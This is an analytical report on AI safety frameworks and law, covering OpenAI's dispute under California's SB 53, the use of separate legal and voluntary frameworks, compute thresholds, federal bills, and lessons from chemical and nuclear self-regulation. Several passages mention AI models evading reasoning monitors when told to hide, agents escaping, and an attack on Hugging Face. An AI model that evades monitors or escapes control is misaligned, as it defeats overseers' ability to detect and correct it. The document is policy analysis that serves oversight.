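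The complaint relies on the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High. The Midas Project argued that the model's rating had triggered this clause, that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place, and that SB 53 obliged the company to follow its framework.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the clause as requiring the safeguards only if a model has both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for long periods. It said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was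 relying on substitute tests.

OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is the weakest part of this defence. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive evidence the model was High in cybersecurity, but was treating it as High. It also had no definitive measure of the model's autonomy, but it resolved that uncertainty in its own favour. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

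The timing of the clarification is also awkward, because OpenAI published it alongside the model that it exempted from the clause. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if the safety report only explained the clause, but if the report changed it, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

A court could consider two separate offences: failing to comply with the framework and making a misleading statement about compliance. The law has no good-faith exception for the first, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not be a defence. On the second, the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws attention to the system card's introduction, which says the High rating was activating "the associated safeguards". OpenAI could defend itself against this charge by showing that it made the statement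 reasonably and in good faith.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026. The same clause came up again after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the safeguards in place. The California Department of Justice served a subpoena on 29 September in its investigation of that attack (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Neither the subpoena nor the state's November lawsuit over escapes by OpenAI's agents resolves the February complaint.

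### Why companies now keep two documents

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its official framework under SB 53 and as its public summary for the European code. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

This division probably reduces what California can enforce. The February dispute was over what the Preparedness Framework meant, and in its reported answer OpenAI didn't deny that the framework was binding. Now that OpenAI uses another framework to comply with SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not violate the law. One example is the promise to halt development at Critical. Under the new framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, but there is no equally explicit rule for halting development.

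The Governance Framework describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and leaves manipulation largely to later research. It does not assign particular safeguards to any tier. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and says its measures will be "appropriate" to the model.

In September, the Midas Project made another complaint, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 and an earlier preview of GPT-5.6 without publishing the models' tiers or an assessment of loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports finding no mention of the tiers in the system cards. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

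The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because the top tier is nearly identical to Critical and OpenAI had publicly rated Astra as Critical. It matters more for loss of control, where a model reaches the second tier partly by reliably evading detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's tests had shown that Astra could sometimes evade detection when told to hide, so readers had good reason to want to know its tier.

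The complaint also has some basis in the law, which requires a summary of the results of any assessment made under the framework. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk. If it reviewed them for Astra, it should probably have summarised the results. But it could answer that it promised tiers only where practicable and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

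Anthropic also keeps two documents. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, one of which Williams and Freund identify as the Frontier Compliance Framework. The separation is reasonable because the voluntary policy covers threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, while California's definition begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

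On some subjects, the law now requires more than Anthropic's voluntary policy does. SB 53 covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic had dropped from that policy. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework covered these risks.

Companies may be more willing to make ambitious promises outside the legal document, since they won't be fined for missing a goal. But the public may assume that a company's best-known policy is the one the state enforces. SB 53 offers some protection, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the compliance document. The state could act if Anthropic claimed in its voluntary policy to have a safeguard it lacked, but it would be much harder to punish the company for abandoning a promise it had made sincerely.

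### The legal minimum and the voluntary additions

| Matter | Legal minimum in California | Examples of voluntary additions |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk | Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds for AI research, which the law doesn't name |
| Security | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
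| Internal use | Manage the risks and send the state confidential summaries | Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| Outside review | Describe the use of third parties and disclose their part in assessing each model | Anthropic requires external review in certain cases; both companies have embedded evaluators |
| Pausing | None; the company must review its risk assessments before release or extensive internal use | OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical; Anthropic promises delays in two situations that depend on competitors |

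The law adds most on internal use, because it gives a state agency regular information that most companies had not published. It adds much less on outside review. A company could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider took part, and when one does, the company can set the terms. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, but Mission Local reports that they agreed to examine only 18 days and not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

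The European code goes further in several places. It calls on signatories to protect their models against insiders, bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies, and proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. This last condition is the closest any of the three comes to requiring a pause, though the company still decides whether the risks are acceptable. The White House Accord would add outside auditors for its six signatories but imposes no legal duty.

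### Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations

California and New York identify frontier models by the computation used to train them. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

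If Kaplan counted computation the way SB 53 does, those models are not "frontier models" under the law. The law adds later training to the original run, so a model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its original run and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and exceed the threshold. The law doesn't mention computation used for experiments or for generating training data.

For a model below the line, SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a report at release or to tell the state about critical incidents, though it encourages the company to report them. The company itself is probably still covered, because training one model above the line is enough and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". Its safety staff also keep their whistleblower protection when they report catastrophic dangers from its smaller models.

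Anthropic's voluntary policy fills much of this gap, since its Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, however much compute was used to train it. OpenAI likewise says that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. So a voluntary promise may be the main protection against risks from some of the most capable models, and the state may have no power to enforce it.

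As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the legal compute thresholds. If methods became three times as efficient each year, as in an example in Anthropic's policy, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover models with that ability for about two years longer than California's threshold of 10²⁶. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk.

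California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders can't. The simplest remedy would be to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations. That would cover more models but probably subject few more companies to the fullest duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. The Legislature would have to make the change.

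### The bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires a frontier safety framework. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What it would make compulsory | Closest voluntary practice |
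|---|---|---|
| All three | Government evaluations, with the power to block a model | Testing by the US institute, which can't stop a release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Companies' own thresholds |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Companies' own safety reviews before release |
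| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on the growth of capabilities if the government requires them | Embedded evaluators; Anthropic's release delay and 14-day wait |

The power to block a model resembles the conditional commitment in METR's 2023 proposal, except that the government, rather than the company, would decide whether a model is too dangerous. That would remove the main weakness of the voluntary version. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the regulator would have to make that decision without binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which no voluntary framework described here does. Hugging Face might have had a claim under such a rule.

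Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This nearly reverses the burden of proof Anthropic had accepted for Claude Opus 4. The power is also much weaker than the power to block training and release that Amodei favoured six weeks later.

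The draft would also have overridden some state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so broad wording in the draft could have ended California's power to enforce companies' frameworks. Anthropic said the passage was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign any bill, and he said in November that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation". Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January, they would not apply until the summer of 2028.

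## Safety standards written by the chemical and nuclear industries

AI developers' frameworks are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. Chemical companies and nuclear utilities began writing safety standards for themselves decades earlier, and researchers have studied the results. Members of the chemical industry's programme did not cut pollution faster than other companies in its first years, though they may have had fewer serious accidents. American nuclear plants became much safer after the industry began inspecting itself, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the inspections.

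### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so one careless company damaged the reputation of all the others.

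The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, product handling and emergency planning with neighbours. Companies had to carry out certain activities but set their own targets. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

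Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. A member of the association's board described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

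By October 2002, the programme had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates compulsory independent certification for all participants to 2005. King believes his research with Lenox helped bring about improvements. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role.

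### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using the reports of toxic emissions that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies up to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

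The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the smallest spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

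The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members were dirtier than comparable non-members and reduced their relative emissions more slowly. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing the public's attention to them.

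The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This second method relied only on data from companies that joined or left the programme during the period, and few did, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It is safer to conclude that they found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster.

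### Companies that choose to join

Suppose members emit 120 units of pollution for every 100 from similar non-members (invented figures). The programme might have made its members careless, or companies with bad records might have joined because they had the most to gain from good publicity. The comparison can't show which explanation is right. This problem, called selection, can bias a study in either direction. The programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, and better than it is if they join when they are about to reduce it anyway.

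Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect the plant being measured. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it shouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pollution at Louisiana plants still changes when pressure elsewhere pushes their owners into the programme, the programme is probably the cause. The method fails if plants with the same owner share cleaner technology, because pressure in New Jersey would then affect Louisiana directly.

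The published study covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample fell by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of average progress. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published study found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

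### A better result for accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 percent. A second method, which matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, estimated a reduction of only 0.66.

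*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the study, gives unadjusted rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. The programme looks harmful until the researchers allow for the possibility that more dangerous plants were more likely to join.

The main estimate is also imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. The model also estimates that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 of the kinds most closely related to the codes. These figures can't both be right, because the second group is part of the first. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but the figure of 69 percent deserves little confidence.

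Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to incentives. Preventing accidents lowers a company's liability and insurance costs, and managers can do much of it by paying more attention to safety. Workers also want to avoid getting hurt. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company gained little by emitting less. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings, which may have been enough to make them work on preventing accidents, since that was already in their interest.

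If this explanation is right, AI developers' voluntary standards should work best where safety also benefits the company. Securing model weights against theft, for example, protects a valuable asset, whereas delaying a profitable model mostly benefits other people.

### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 threatened every American nuclear utility. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). "Changing Business as Usual", a chapter in the 2011 report of the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examines INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

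At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to every nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on site and several more preparing and writing up their findings. They watched how people worked, including how operators handled simulated emergencies, and avoided checklists because they didn't want plants to aim only for compliance.

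INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public so that staff will speak frankly, but once a year its president reveals them all to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. In 2011, an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at that meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

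Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility that owned a nuclear plant and dozens of other plants, thought INPO succeeded mainly because chief executives were involved in this way. He said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was happening at the nuclear plant but knew less about his coal plants.

Poor grades also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees INPO's assessments and charges less to insure better plants. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover. No utility had left by 2011.

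The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also inspects plants and can shut them down. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an example of how it and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can work together. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

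INPO has since changed its inspections. In its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), it describes smaller visits between full peer reviews, more attention to weaker plants, and continuous monitoring of data from every plant. INPO can suspend a member that won't cooperate. If it learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure someone tells the NRC.

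### Whether INPO made plants safer

The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly after 1979. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of this change. INPO reports that industrial accidents and radiation doses remain near record lows. It also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and that its goal of halving the number of consequential events is "proving to be challenging".

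INPO's effect on nuclear safety is harder to measure because every nuclear utility belonged to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. NRC inspections and operators' growing experience could also explain safety improvements. Jeff Place of INPO says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit.

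Changes of ownership may also have helped. About half of the country's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies, mostly around 2001. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales, perhaps because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. But unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are noisy, as Hausman acknowledges in a summary for LSE (2014). *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems with data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect. The effect on emergency shutdowns was not significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The sales could not explain improvements in the 1980s and 1990s.

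The system has also failed badly at least once. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had not adequately reviewed experience from other reactors. Sharing such experience is one of INPO's main jobs, so it probably shares some responsibility for the failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

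### Conditions that differed

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None required | Regular visits by INPO staff and people from other utilities | Evaluators inside some companies, by invitation |
| Cost of poor performance | Pressure from peers; expulsion only on paper | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, possible suspension | Bad publicity; fines for breaking certain laws |
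| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Partly shared, but companies also present themselves as safer than rivals |
| Regulator in reserve | Government agencies that enforced the law but not the codes | The NRC, which can shut a plant | State and EU regulators; no federal law on frontier models |

The chemical and nuclear industries each had a shared reputation to protect, so a shared reputation was evidently not enough to ensure effective self-regulation. It even gave companies a reason to do little, because each could benefit from the industry's better image while others did the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation. A trade association can also protect its industry's reputation through publicity without reducing the danger.

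King and Lenox thought that effective programmes might need penalties imposed by informed outsiders. INPO's inspectors come from within the industry, but the NRC and the insurer can act on what they find. The oil spill commission gives an example of a programme without such backing. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns underestimated the danger of falling house prices.

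Two industries are too few to show which condition matters most, since INPO had all of them at once. INPO also had few members, and price regulation limited competition among them.

### Where AI development is different

INPO's inspectors deal with a limited number of reactor designs at fixed sites, and after decades of experience they know what a well-run plant looks like. AI developers release new models every few months, and their evaluators are still working out what to measure. Inspectors who came every two years would miss several generations of models. INPO's continuous monitoring is closer to the work that evaluators now do inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

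Rivalry between AI developers is a bigger obstacle. When INPO began, a utility in Michigan took few customers from one in Pennsylvania, so it lost little by lending an engineer to inspect the other's plant. AI developers compete over capability, which is also the main source of the danger. A Google engineer who inspected Anthropic's training would learn things that could help Google build a stronger model. The oil spill commission expected a similar problem with drilling technology. Some American utilities now compete with one another and still share safety information through INPO, but they can withhold their market data without hiding anything an inspector needs. An AI developer often can't keep its secrets without also hiding information about its risks, which is a good reason to use independent evaluators instead of rivals' staff.

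AI also lacks the kind of data that made the studies of Responsible Care possible. King and Lenox could measure pollution because the law required both members and non-members to report it. California's reporting rule for AI incidents covers only a narrow class of events, and scores for AI companies mostly measure what the companies publish. To find out whether a voluntary standard reduces harm, researchers would need all developers, including those that hadn't adopted it, to report break-ins, escapes from test environments and serious misuse in the same way.
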